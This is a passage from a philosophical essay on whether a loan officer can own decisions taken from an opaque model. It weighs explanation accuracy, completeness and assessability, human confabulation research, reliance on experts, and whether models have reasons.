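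Completeness is harder to check. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) describe a hiring process in which gender influences decisions, but one candidate's qualifications are enough to get her the job. An explanation that lists only her qualifications fully supports the right output but leaves out gender. They prove that such an omission is detectable if two cases differ only in the hidden feature and receive different decisions. No such pair includes the applicant with all three features, because changing her postcode alone makes no difference. The officer would have to compare two other people, both with low debt, one living in a listed postcode and one outside it. Schneider and colleagues note that nobody can check every possible input, and a suitable pair may not be in the data.

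A hidden ground matters less if the officer would have accepted it. But whoever writes the explanation usually doesn't know which grounds she would accept, so the safe course is to include every ground that was enough to produce the outcome.

An accurate and complete explanation can still be useless to the decision-maker. If it refers to "input 3", she cannot judge whether that input ought to count. Sometimes she also needs to know how a fact counted. In another version of Herbert's case, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university, and Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Baum and colleagues point out that the system may treat the bribe as evidence of bad character, or it may merely have stopped giving her credit for the degree. Herbert might agree with one of these reasons and not the other. *In defence of post-hoc explanations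 in medical AI* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Hatherley and colleagues, reports a related complaint from critics that even an explanation that replicated a model's reasoning would not by itself justify accepting the output. The user would still have to decide whether the reasoning was any good.

Here is how four possible explanations would fare for the applicant with all three features:

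| Explanation | Accurate | Complete | Assessable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the high debt, the model would have approved the loan | No | No | Yes |
| The short job history and high debt were together enough for a refusal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Input 3 was enough for a refusal, and so were inputs 1 and 2 together | Yes | Yes | No |
| The listed postcode was enough for a refusal, and so were the short job history and high debt together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

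An officer who reads the last of these can reject the postcode as a reason and still refuse the loan because of the debt and job history. She would then no longer be adopting the output just because the model gave it.

Any of the four explanations could reach the loan officer before or after she decides. Baum and colleagues require that the person in charge have the explanation at the time of the decision. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) gives a reason for this from legal practice. Officials who know they must give reasons decide more slowly and carefully, and tend towards decisions that good reasons can support. An explanation of a machine's output, written for the person affected, has no such influence on the decision. The paper mainly concerns machines that have replaced the human decision-maker. The loan officer has not been replaced,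 so a post-hoc explanation, which comes after the model's output, can still reach her before she signs. An explanation that the lender generates only for the refusal letter comes too late to influence her decision.

The officer must also have it herself. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how assumptions and doubts drop out as an analysis passes from analyst to summary to briefing, so that the person who authorises a commitment lacks grounds that others in the organisation had. Hill thinks the size of this gap depends on more than the model's opacity. An opaque model can come with usable evidence of its accuracy and limits, while the caveats about an explainable one can be lost before they reach the decision-maker. But Hill is asking whether a commitment is warranted, and good evidence about an opaque model may warrant the officer's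 reliance on it without explaining why it refused this applicant.

### Strong and weak versions

In a strong version of the requirement, the officer must be able to reconstruct every ground of every decision she signs, however little it contributed. In a weaker version, she must be able to reconstruct only the value-laden grounds that decided the case in front of her. A ground is value-laden if accepting it involves a judgement about what ought to count, or how much. For example, holding someone's postcode against them requires such a judgement, but converting their monthly income into an annual figure does not.

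Most authors want something closer to the weaker version. Zeiser is concerned with values that significantly influence the outcome. Baum and colleagues want explanations to cite information that actually contributed, "and not … confabulations", but only the most relevant of it, since people explaining their own actions rarely give more than one or two reasons. American credit law has a comparable standard for the notices lenders send rejected applicants. As Shanklin and colleagues explain, the official interpretation of Regulation B requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors "actually considered or scored", and forbids leaving out any principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. A notice could therefore pass the tests of accuracy and completeness, at least for principal reasons, but fail the test of assessability.

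For the weaker version, it is hard to say which grounds "decided" a case. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values gives each of the two paired factors 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either of the paired factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Choosing the ground that would have made the biggest difference if changed alone avoids this problem, but by that standard nothing decided the case of the loan applicant with all three features, because changing any one of them would have made no difference.

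A better standard for ownership is to look for every set of facts that was enough to produce the output but would not be enough if any fact were removed. The applicant with all three features has two such sets: the postcode alone, and the job history together with the debt. An applicant with a short job history and high debt who lives elsewhere has only the second. The officer can own that refusal without learning that the model also penalises the postcode, because that rule had no part in it.

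The strong version makes premise 4 easy to defend. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make the model unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it must differ from the model's behavior on some inputs. Both arguments are persuasive about explanations of a whole model, but they do not show that an explanation of a single case must be wrong. The two sets just given are exactly right about this applicant and are not a copy of F. So under the weaker version, premise 4 has to be established separately for each explanation method.

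Rudin has another argument that does bear on single cases. She thinks that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, nobody can trust any of them. An officer who cannot tell correct explanations from incorrect ones may have a true belief about a refusal's grounds nine times out of ten, but it is doubtful whether she knows them, as premise 3 requires. The argument needs a single standard throughout, though, so it would be a mistake to defend premise 4 with the strong version and then rely on the weaker one to make premises 1 and 3 sound reasonable.

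### Whether the requirement asks for too much

Critics may object that nobody could reconstruct what a large model does, and that nobody would learn anything from the result. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models that write out their reasoning, supports the first point by stating that a truly faithful account would have to interpret things people cannot comprehend, such as all of the model's activation values (the numbers its units produce as it runs). It therefore tests behaviour, by checking whether the written reasoning is consistent with the answer and whether changing the reasoning changes what follows. The second point is just as easy to grant, since the officer would learn nothing about why an applicant is a bad risk from a printout of several billion multiplications.

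This objection works against requiring the officer to know the operations that computed the outcome, but few people would defend that requirement. She needs to know the grounds of the outcome, meaning the facts it depended on. A programmer could write F as "C or (A and B)" or as "(C or A) and (C or B)". The two formulas take different steps but give the same answer for every possible applicant. An officer who knew only one of them would lack nothing that bears on whether the refusal is hers.

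Even the grounds might be too numerous. Suppose a model refuses anyone with at least 12 of 23 warning signs. An applicant with all 23 satisfies the condition in 1,352,078 ways, one for each set of 12. But the rule fits in one sentence, so a long list of grounds does not always require a long explanation. The problem is more serious if a model's grounds have no short description in terms that people use. Baum and colleagues take this possibility seriously, along with the possibility that a model has no process of reasoning to describe. They reply that reason explanations of human actions are also approximations of something much more complicated, and that people still find them useful. But the argument requires more than usefulness. An approximation that left out the postcode could be useful to the officer in most cases and still conceal a ground she would reject.

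Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular tasks or particular regions of the input. This fits Zeiser's view that ownership also comes in degrees. An explanation method might be reliable for salaried applicants and poor for the self-employed, in which case the officer could own more of her decisions about the first group, as long as she knew where the method failed. She would need good measurements to know that, but according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still assess faithfulness through indirect proxies, and the results vary with the task and the model.

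A critic could also object that no one should have to meet a condition this demanding, but the argument does not blame the officer for failing to meet it. If no one can understand the grounds of a model's output, the natural conclusion is that no one who adopts it owns the resulting judgement. A lender that cares only about accuracy and liability can accept that. The objection would be much more damaging if people also failed the condition when they decide without machines, as they may, since they are often mistaken about their own reasons and regularly act on expert advice they cannot check. Premise 1 would then deny them ownership of decisions that everyone regards as theirs.

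## Whether people meet the requirement without machines

Suppose the loan officer works without a model. She interviews an applicant, refuses him and says that his debts were too high. In fact she approves other people with the same debts, and she refused this man because he turned up unshaven. She gave the wrong reason and could not reconstruct the real one if asked, yet almost anyone would call the refusal her decision. If they are right, the first premise of the argument from reconstruction is false.

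### How well people know their own grounds

Psychologists have long suspected that people are often in this position. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

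They also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds of this hint, by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third said the hint had helped them. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

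Nisbett and Wilson proposed that someone who explains her own choice is really judging what would plausibly cause such a choice. Their main evidence is that people who had only read descriptions of the experiments predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. On this theory, people are right about their grounds when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. The officer would cite high debt whether debt or stubble caused the refusal, because only debt is a plausible cause.

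The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A factor can also be necessary for a response without being the most important influence on it, so participants who cited something else may have been partly right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. The sceptical reading does have a gap, because a shopper who praises the knit may be right about why she thinks the stockings are good and wrong only about why she picked that pair over three others just like it.

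The stocking study compares groups, so it cannot show that any particular shopper was mistaken. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a method that could identify individual mistakes. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% on the most generous count. The reasons they gave for choices they had not made were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

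Other studies have found choice blindness in several countries and on more serious subjects. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants in Singapore immediately noticed 16.9% of the switched faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed people's answers to a survey of moral opinions. 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to a Swedish election survey, and people caught at most 22% of the changes.

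The rate of detection, however, depends heavily on the method. In *Depolarizing American voters*, a study of US political opinions, participants corrected 12% of the changes in one experiment, which used a paper survey and a magic trick, but 41% in a second experiment with a different design. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents spoke up at once, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), an online survey in Argentina, people let 55% of altered answers stand. They were less confident in those answers than in their real ones, which suggests that they had partly registered the changes.

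Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely give reasons that cannot have been theirs, but not that they are usually wrong about choices nobody has tampered with. Johansson and colleagues could not tell reasons for tampered choices from reasons for untampered ones by their tone or detail, but true and invented accounts can sound alike.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested ordinary choices more directly. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Decision scientists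 asked to predict the result for homes had expected 0.44. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of someone's choices, and were paid for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the person who had made the choices. This is evidence against the idea that people know no more about their own choices than an outsider does.

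A loan application is much more like a table of nine attributes than a photograph of a face. An officer who decides from the file probably has a fair idea of which factors influenced her. She is more likely to be wrong about them after an interview, where the applicant's face and clothes can influence her without appearing on any form. Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to social choices, because people may not want to know about their biases or admit them.

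### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence of people's limited self-knowledge to argue that critics hold machines to a standard that nobody applies to people. A judge explains a sentence by giving her reasons, not by describing what happened in her brain. Similarly, we say that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a home. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of models should be at the same level. They support a legal right to explanation, but object to demands such as one from a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 opposed using any system that substantially affects someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions.

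Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think the double standard may arise because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide, and so ask less of human decision-makers.

This criticism only partly applies to the reconstruction requirement, because the requirement concerns what an outcome depended on, not the operations that computed it. But Zerilli and colleagues also say that people are frequently mistaken about their real motives, which is a problem for the requirement. If the officer's refusal of the unshaven man is her own even though she believes a false account of it, it is unclear why a refusal she took from a model along with a false explanation could not also be her own.

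But equal treatment could mean asking more of people instead of less of machines. Institutions often do ask more of people, using juries, committees and appeals partly because they do not trust one person's account of her own reasoning. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) cites the research on confabulation to give a similar warning that a plausible rationale from a person or a language model is not evidence of what produced the decision.

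Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm's ability to show why its decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and contestability than transparency does. They may be right, but showing that a decision is correct would not make it the officer's own, for the reason Davidson gave: a good reason for a refusal may have had nothing to do with why she refused.

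### What giving a reason commits a person to

According to a view that philosophers call mindshaping, someone who gives a reason for a decision also commits herself to applying that reason in future, and others hold her to it. If a recruiter says that she rejected a candidate for lack of experience and then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues will want to know why. Under this pressure, a reason that she made up may become a true description of how she decides. An explanation tool has no such influence, because it describes a model without changing it. On this view, people's reasons are better guides to their conduct than the experiments suggest, and the double standard is partly justified.

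Some evidence suggests that stating reasons has a lasting effect. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about their answers to a political question, and the resulting shift in attitude was still present a week later, especially among those who had argued for the altered answer. In the Singapore study, preferences shifted towards the face people thought they had chosen, but the change lasted only minutes. In face-to-face interviews in Buenos Aires, Rieznik and colleagues told voters that their altered answers put them closer to the opposing candidate, and none switched. None of these experiments followed officials over a series of real decisions, where the pressure to be consistent should be strongest.

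Even if the pressure works, it comes too late to change the reason for the decision that the person was explaining. If an officer says that she refused the unshaven man because of his debts, and is strict about debt from then on, she will refuse later applicants because of their debts, but she still refused him because he was unshaven.

A model also makes it harder for the officer to act consistently with the reasons she gives. Suppose F refuses an applicant who has a short job history and a listed postcode, and the officer, knowing nothing about the postcode, says the job history was the reason. F then approves an applicant who also has a short job history but whose postcode is not listed. An officer working alone would have to weigh the second application herself, and would probably notice that approving it contradicted her earlier reason. With the model, the approval is already on her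 screen. She can still notice the inconsistency and refuse to sign, so she can keep to her reasons even without any feedback between the explanation tool and the model. But this depends on her remembering those reasons and being willing to override the model.

### A bias she would disown

Another reply to Zerilli and colleagues is that a person's motives are hers even when she misreports them. The officer's distaste for unshaven men is her own, so she could own her refusal of the unshaven man without being able to explain it. She could still fail to own a refusal that she took from F, because F's treatment of postcodes is not hers.

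Suppose that the distaste would horrify her, because she thinks appearance has nothing to do with creditworthiness and tells every trainee so. If a motive is hers simply because it operates in her head, then a hypnotist's suggestion is hers too, and ownership has little to do with her judgement. If a motive is hers only when it fits her values, then the distaste isn't hers for the same reason the postcode isn't, which is that she would reject either one if she found out about it.

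Smith might answer that the officer's distaste is itself a judgement. Whatever she tells trainees, part of her takes stubble as a sign of unreliability, and her refusal expresses that. This is plausible if the same attitude shows in how she treats colleagues and whom she trusts with her keys. It is much less plausible for the shoppers, who presumably had no views about the right-hand end of a table. So an unreported influence can affect what a person does without revealing what she thinks.

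The officer's hidden motives still differ from the hidden factors in the model. Hers usually come from her upbringing, training and earlier decisions, and some began as reasons she could have stated. An experienced officer may sense that something is wrong with an application because she once learned what inflated income figures look like, even though she has forgotten the lesson. This kind of history, which she lacks with F, gives her some grounds for treating a hunch as her own judgement, although prejudices can be acquired in the same way.

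Someone who accepts premise 1 should therefore say that the refusal of the unshaven man was not fully the officer's own. That sounds odd mostly because she caused the refusal, had the authority to make it and is accountable for it, none of which is in dispute. The conclusion also fits how she would probably react to learning the truth. She would want to reopen the file, because the refusal was not the judgement she had meant to make.

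### Relying on experts

Reliance on experts poses a harder problem for the requirement than bias does, because bias is a failing and relying on experts is not. A doctor treats a patient for dangerously high potassium because a laboratory reported it, though she could not reproduce the analysis. A minister closes a fishery because a scientist says the stock is collapsing, though he could not follow the calculations. If these decisions are not their own, then few decisions in a modern hospital or government are the decision-maker's own.

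Part of the answer is what the expert supplies. The laboratory tells the doctor that the patient's potassium is high, and she judges that this fact is a reason for treatment. The chemistry explains how the laboratory knows the fact, but it isn't a further reason to treat the patient. F gives the officer only a verdict, without the facts behind it. The minister would be in the officer's position if the scientist had said only "close the fishery".

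A lender could make the two cases more alike by following Zeiser's suggestion and limiting its model to descriptive outputs, such as a probability of default. But an officer who objects to refusing people because of where they live may object just as much to raising their estimated probability of default for the same reason.

People sometimes adopt an expert's verdict with good reason. Four things may make this more acceptable than adopting a model's output.

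One is a track record, but a model can have a better one than many experts. A lender can test its model on thousands of past loans, while a scientist may have advised on only a few comparable fisheries. Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that records are not all equally informative. Human opacity is much the same from person to person and changed slowly as humans evolved, whereas developers build AI systems from very different data and for different goals. He worries that a model may discriminate in new ways that nobody has learned to look for. This is a good reason not to infer much about one lender's model from another's. It is a weaker reason to doubt a model's own record if its parameters stay fixed, since it will treat the same application the same way every time, while a tired loan officer may not. But a good record, as with Bob and his cancer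 software, justifies relying on a source without showing what its advice was based on.

Experts can also answer questions. The doctor can call the laboratory and ask whether red blood cells burst in the sample, which would make the potassium reading falsely high. The officer can test a model by changing an entry in the application and resubmitting it. This may tell her more than asking a person would, since people are unreliable about what would have changed their minds. A language model can also reply in words, though it may misdescribe its own method. Unlike an expert, a model has no reputation or job to lose if its answer is false. The developer's staff do, but they could answer her only if they knew what the model relied on.

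Doctors and laboratory scientists also share professional standards. A doctor does not need to check whether the laboratory adjusted a result because of the patient's address, since she knows that no competent laboratory would. Nobody can assume that a model ignores the address, but an auditor can test whether it does. An auditor testing F would find that changing only the postcode changed the output for three of the four combinations of job history and debt.

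The last difference concerns value choices. Laboratories commonly flag a result as abnormal if it falls outside the range that covers the middle 95% of healthy people. They accept that about one healthy person in twenty will be flagged, and a doctor can find that out and allow for it. A lender can likewise publish what its model predicts, what level of risk leads to a refusal and which facts the model may not use. Experts are not always so open, and a minister may never learn how cautious his scientist was being, though the scientist could usually tell him. If training produced F's rule about postcodes, nobody at the lender chose it, and there may be no one who could tell the officer about it.

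### How much of the requirement survives

The doctor owns her decision to treat even though she has not reconstructed everything it depended on, so the strong version of the requirement is too demanding. If the requirement covered only value-laden grounds, doctors would not need to know the laboratory's chemistry, but they would still need to know its value choices, including how it sets its ranges, which many could not explain. They do have good reason to think they would accept the method if they looked into it, and that seems to be enough. The officer's belief that she would accept whatever F relied on is not as well supported, because she has no evidence about what that might be.

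Some would go further and replace reconstruction with a readiness to answer for the decision and revise it. This has some appeal in the case of the unshaven man, where an officer who reopens the file on learning of her bias seems to be taking responsibility for her own judgement. But she can revise the decision only if she finds out, perhaps from a colleague who sat in on the interview. With F, an explanation that mentioned only debt and job history would make her less likely to find out, however ready she was to change her mind. And if readiness were enough, even refusals she signed without reading would be her own, as long as she was willing to listen to complaints.

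A more defensible requirement is that the decision-maker knows the value-laden grounds that decided the case, or has good evidence that she would accept them, and is prepared to revise the decision if she turns out to be wrong. People deciding from a file usually meet this requirement, if Morris and colleagues are right about how well people know what influenced them. People misled by a bias do not, though they may be unable to tell. An officer using a model could meet it without a separate explanation of every output if the lender showed her the results of a thorough audit and she agreed with how the model combined the facts it used. F would fail such an audit because of the postcode.

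## Whether a model has reasons that a person could take over

Suppose the loan officer takes over an unfinished file from a colleague, who tells her he recommended a refusal because the applicant's payslips look altered. If she agrees that this matters, she can refuse the loan for the same reason he would have. The argument from reconstruction seems to require the officer to do something similar with a model, by finding out what the output depended on and accepting it as a reason. But it isn't obvious that a model has reasons, and if it has none, no explanation can pass them on to her.

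### Causes, motives and justifications

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of AI, quotes an example from Maria Alvarez in which John punches Peter for betraying him. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, but his reason for punching Peter is the betrayal itself. Alvarez calls the knowledge an explanatory reason and the betrayal a motivating reason, which may or may not justify the punch.

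The model refused the applicant in the third row of the loan table because of her postcode, so the postcode explains the refusal. Whether it justifies the refusal depends on what is true of people who live there and on what is fair, and someone could work that out without looking at the model. It is harder to say whether the postcode was the model's motivating reason, because that seems to require that the model took her postcode as a point in favour of refusing her.

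The answer also depends on what the output means. *Making AI Intelligible* notes that we need to know exactly what an output means before we can ask for the reason behind it. If "refuse" means that a loan applicant will probably default, her postcode may be good evidence for it, but it may not be enough if "refuse" means that the lender ought to turn her away. Someone can believe that people in a district default more often and still think it wrong to hold this against one of them. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) similarly argues that people affected by a decision want to know why the outcome is right as well as how the system produced it, and that a description of the process does not tell them why it is right.

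### Disagreeing with a system

Baum and colleagues think that the person in charge needs the system's motivating reasons. They hold Herbert responsible for discriminating against April only if he could have known about it. An explanation could make that possible, even if the system never used her race. If the explanation cited her university, her hobbies and her zip code, Herbert might notice that the university is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and begin to doubt the recommendation.

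They also pose a dilemma for anyone who puts a person in charge of an unexplained system. They argue that the system is pointless when it agrees with the person, who would have made the same choice without it, and that when it disagrees, the person may be as stuck as Herbert was over April. The claim about agreement is too strong, because a second opinion that agrees with the first can reasonably make someone more confident, provided the two don't share a mistake. But Herbert can't rule out a shared mistake without some idea of what the system relied on, so an explanation is still useful to him.

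Baum and colleagues want explanations to give motivating reasons, not only justifying ones, because systems make mistakes. Someone may eat spinach for its iron even though it is not a good source of it. Anyone who wants to correct her has to know why she eats it.

They distinguish two kinds of disagreement an explanation might help resolve. In a disagreement of fact, the person and the system represent the world differently. For example, the officer may have proof that an applicant has repaid a loan that the model's data still list as outstanding. In a disagreement of relation, they have the same facts but differ over what those facts count for. For example, the officer and F have the same information about where an applicant lives, but it counts against her only in F's decision.

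Disagreements of relation can be complicated, because one fact can change how much another counts as a reason. Baum and colleagues call a fact that cancels a reason a disabler, and one that weakens it an attenuator. In their Yale case, the bribe by April's mother disables April's degree as a reason to hire her, and the system also counts the bribe against her. They imagine a version of Herbert with low moral character who agrees that the bribe disables the degree but counts the bribe in April's favour, because it shows that her family is rich and well connected.

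The officer can settle a factual disagreement by checking the records, but she has to judge for herself whether a postcode ought to count. Even after she has compared all the reasons, they may not settle the choice. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination".

### Describing a model as an agent

Baum and colleagues propose a "functional picture", in which information counts as a system's motivating reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output. They do not claim that a hiring system is aware of its reasons. Under the functional picture, F has reasons, and the postcode is one of them.

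In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends this way of talking with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is far easier to treat the computer as an agent that knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He thinks that if treating a system as having beliefs and desires makes its behaviour easier to predict, we can simply say that it has them.

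Zerilli uses "beliefs" and "desires" to explain the decisions of a neural network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending from 80 inputs. Its beliefs are the facts about the prisoner and generalisations learned in training, perhaps including that well-behaved prisoners are low-risk. He admits that its desires are trivial, since its only goal is to assign a score. He argues that such an explanation is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, so long as it is brief and lets people predict what the system will do.

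One of Zerilli's examples is an image classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on whether there was snow in the picture. He translates this into a belief that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone who hears this can see that the classification was unjustified, without knowing anything else about the network.

Zerilli's standard of prediction is too weak for ownership, though. He asks that an explanation predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance, and at least as well as people's explanations predict their own decisions. The two-out-of-three imitation of F would probably pass, although it omits the fact that a postcode alone leads to refusal. In Rudin's example, an explanation cites race although the model used only age and criminal history. Zerilli grants that this is somewhat misleading, but thinks the explanation would still be valuable if it predicted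 the scores accurately, because it would have picked up a real correlation. It might well help a prisoner to challenge his score. But a judge who relied on it to make the decision her own would be considering race, which the model did not use, and missing the age and criminal history that it did use.

### Graff's objection

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that Zerilli is mistaken, as are Baum and colleagues. He says that philosophers' theories of motivating reasons fall into two main families, neither of which fits a black-box model.

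Causal and dispositional theories, such as Davidson's, hold that a person's reasons depend on inner states that cause or dispose her to act. These states must involve a normative attitude, meaning that she sees something as counting in favour of what she does. Graff thinks it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude. The loan model F is disposed to return "refuse" whenever the postcode is on the list, but a lock is also disposed to open whenever someone turns the right key, and nobody thinks the lock sees the key as a reason to open. A large neural network is far more complicated than a lock, but someone who thinks it has reasons would need to explain which of those complications give it reasons.

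According to interpretative theories, giving someone's reason means showing her decision in a good light from her own point of view. The colleague who noticed the altered payslips can do this. If the officer asks why they matter, he can reply that people who forge documents often have debts to hide. Graff holds that anyone who offers a reason explanation must be able to answer such questions accurately, and that the decision-maker must have recognisable beliefs and concerns. If an explanation tool lists the postcode as the cause of a refusal, the officer may ask why it should count against anyone. Perhaps a local factory closed or the lender had a bad year there, but F contains nothing about either, so any answer would be a guess about the district and not an account of the model's point of view.

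More detailed knowledge of a network does not obviously help. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) describes a method that assigns "reason vectors" to a network's neurons. It reports that intervening on a neuron according to its vector changes the output as expected, which is evidence that the vectors describe what the neurons do. Graff could accept this evidence and still deny that the network regards anything as a reason. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) also concludes that explanations cannot supply motivating reasons, and recommends justifying models instead of explaining them.

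Part of the dispute is verbal. Baum and colleagues say they are using "motivating reasons" loosely, so they could agree with Graff that F has no attitude to postcodes. The rest is about how talk of a model's reasons affects users. Graff warns that it may create false expectations and lead people to rely on models too much. An officer who hears that the model's reason was the postcode may assume that the model weighed the postcode against the unfairness of using it. Logins (2025), in *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, suggests by contrast that post-hoc methods might improve if they moved from explaining by causes towards explaining by reasons. An experiment could help by giving officers the same information in terms of causes and in terms of reasons, and comparing how often they accepted bad recommendations.

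### Predicting a judgment

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about AI judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a Martian who can predict every word of a judge's ruling from the laws of physics, and a "syntax monster" that can do the same from patterns in earlier texts. Suppose one of them replaces the judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can cite only the arrangement of particles, and the monster only the regularity with which certain characters appear. Neither answer is even an attempt to justify the order. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks any AI system that works by correlation has the same defect, however accurate it is, and mentions loan decisions as another case where this matters.

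The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has argued that an AI judge need only give persuasive reasons for its ruling, not explain how it reached that ruling. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies, much as Davidson might have, that such reasons would have played no part in producing the ruling.

For Ebrahimi Afrouzi, even a judge who mechanically applies a rule has a rationale, because "there is a rule that we should do so" is at least the right kind of answer. This makes the contrast with machines less clear. Suppose that a lender's credit committee wrote F into its manual and a clerk applied it to each applicant. The clerk would have a rationale, if a poor one, but a computer running F would apply the same conditions and return the same answers. The difference seems to be that the committee adopted the clerk's rule and can defend or repeal it. If a lender found F in its model and adopted it as policy, a refusal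 based on F could have the same rationale as the clerk's.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi also assumes that an AI judge predicts what human judges would decide. A lender's model may instead predict whether applicants will repay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi allows that an economist can base a market forecast on correlations alone, because nobody expects a forecast to have a normative basis. A credit score is much like such a forecast. The lender needs a normative basis only for deciding what to do about the score, and the officer could make that decision.

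### Supplying the evaluation herself

If Graff is right, the officer cannot take over the model's reasons, because it has none. She could still meet the reconstruction requirement, which requires her only to accept the model's grounds as reasons. A fact can be her reason for a refusal even if it was never anyone's reason before. High potassium was the doctor's reason for treating her patient, though the laboratory's machine had no reasons. Graff considers causal explanations more appropriate for AI. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, he thinks algorithms should ideally help us decide for reasons we ourselves endorse.

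A causal explanation has to be detailed enough for the decision-maker to evaluate. If Herbert knows only that April would have succeeded without the bribe, he could learn what role the bribe played from further causal information. Suppose two hiring models give every applicant 50 points, add 10 for a Yale degree, and recommend anyone who reaches 60. One model cancels the credit for the degree if there was a bribe, while the other keeps the credit but deducts 10 points for the bribe. Under both models, a Yale graduate would be recommended without the bribe but not with it.

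| Applicant | Score if a bribe cancels the degree | Score if a bribe costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| No degree, no bribe | 50 | 50 |
| Degree, no bribe | 60 | 60 |
| Degree and bribe (April) | 50 | 50 |
| Bribe, no degree | 50 | 40 |

Both models reject April, and both would have recommended her if there had been no bribe. Their results would differ only for an applicant whose mother bribed Yale but who has no Yale degree. Herbert could invent such an applicant, enter her details and look at the score. He would then know how the model counted the bribe, without supposing that it had any view about bribery.

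Even a detailed causal explanation may leave a decision-maker unsure how to interpret a ground for the decision. Zerilli discusses the finding that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. A doctor who knew only that a model treated asthma as a good sign might wrongly conclude that these patients needed less care. They probably recovered more often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The doctor would have to learn this from the hospitals, and knowing whether the model had reasons would not help her. Sometimes, as Zerilli says, nobody can explain a correlation, and then even a detailed account of the system may not show whether its recommendation was justified.

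The officer also has more work to do with a causal explanation than with a colleague's reason. When a colleague gives her a reason, she learns that he thinks it matters, and she can give his opinion some weight. A causal explanation contains no such opinion, so she has to evaluate the model's grounds herself. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that if human judges had to review each AI decision afresh, the AI decisions would be redundant. But they would not be redundant if the system can find something the reviewer would have missed. For example, if the hiring system leads Herbert to see that people like April soon leave for better jobs, he can decide whether that is a good enough reason to reject her.

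### Models that answer in words

A large language model appears to meet some of Graff's conditions. Suppose the lender replaces F with a language model that reads the whole application and recommends refusal, citing high debt and a short job history. If the officer asks why these matter, the model can give her a sensible answer, and another if she questions the first. These answers look much more like a colleague's explanation than a list of inputs does.

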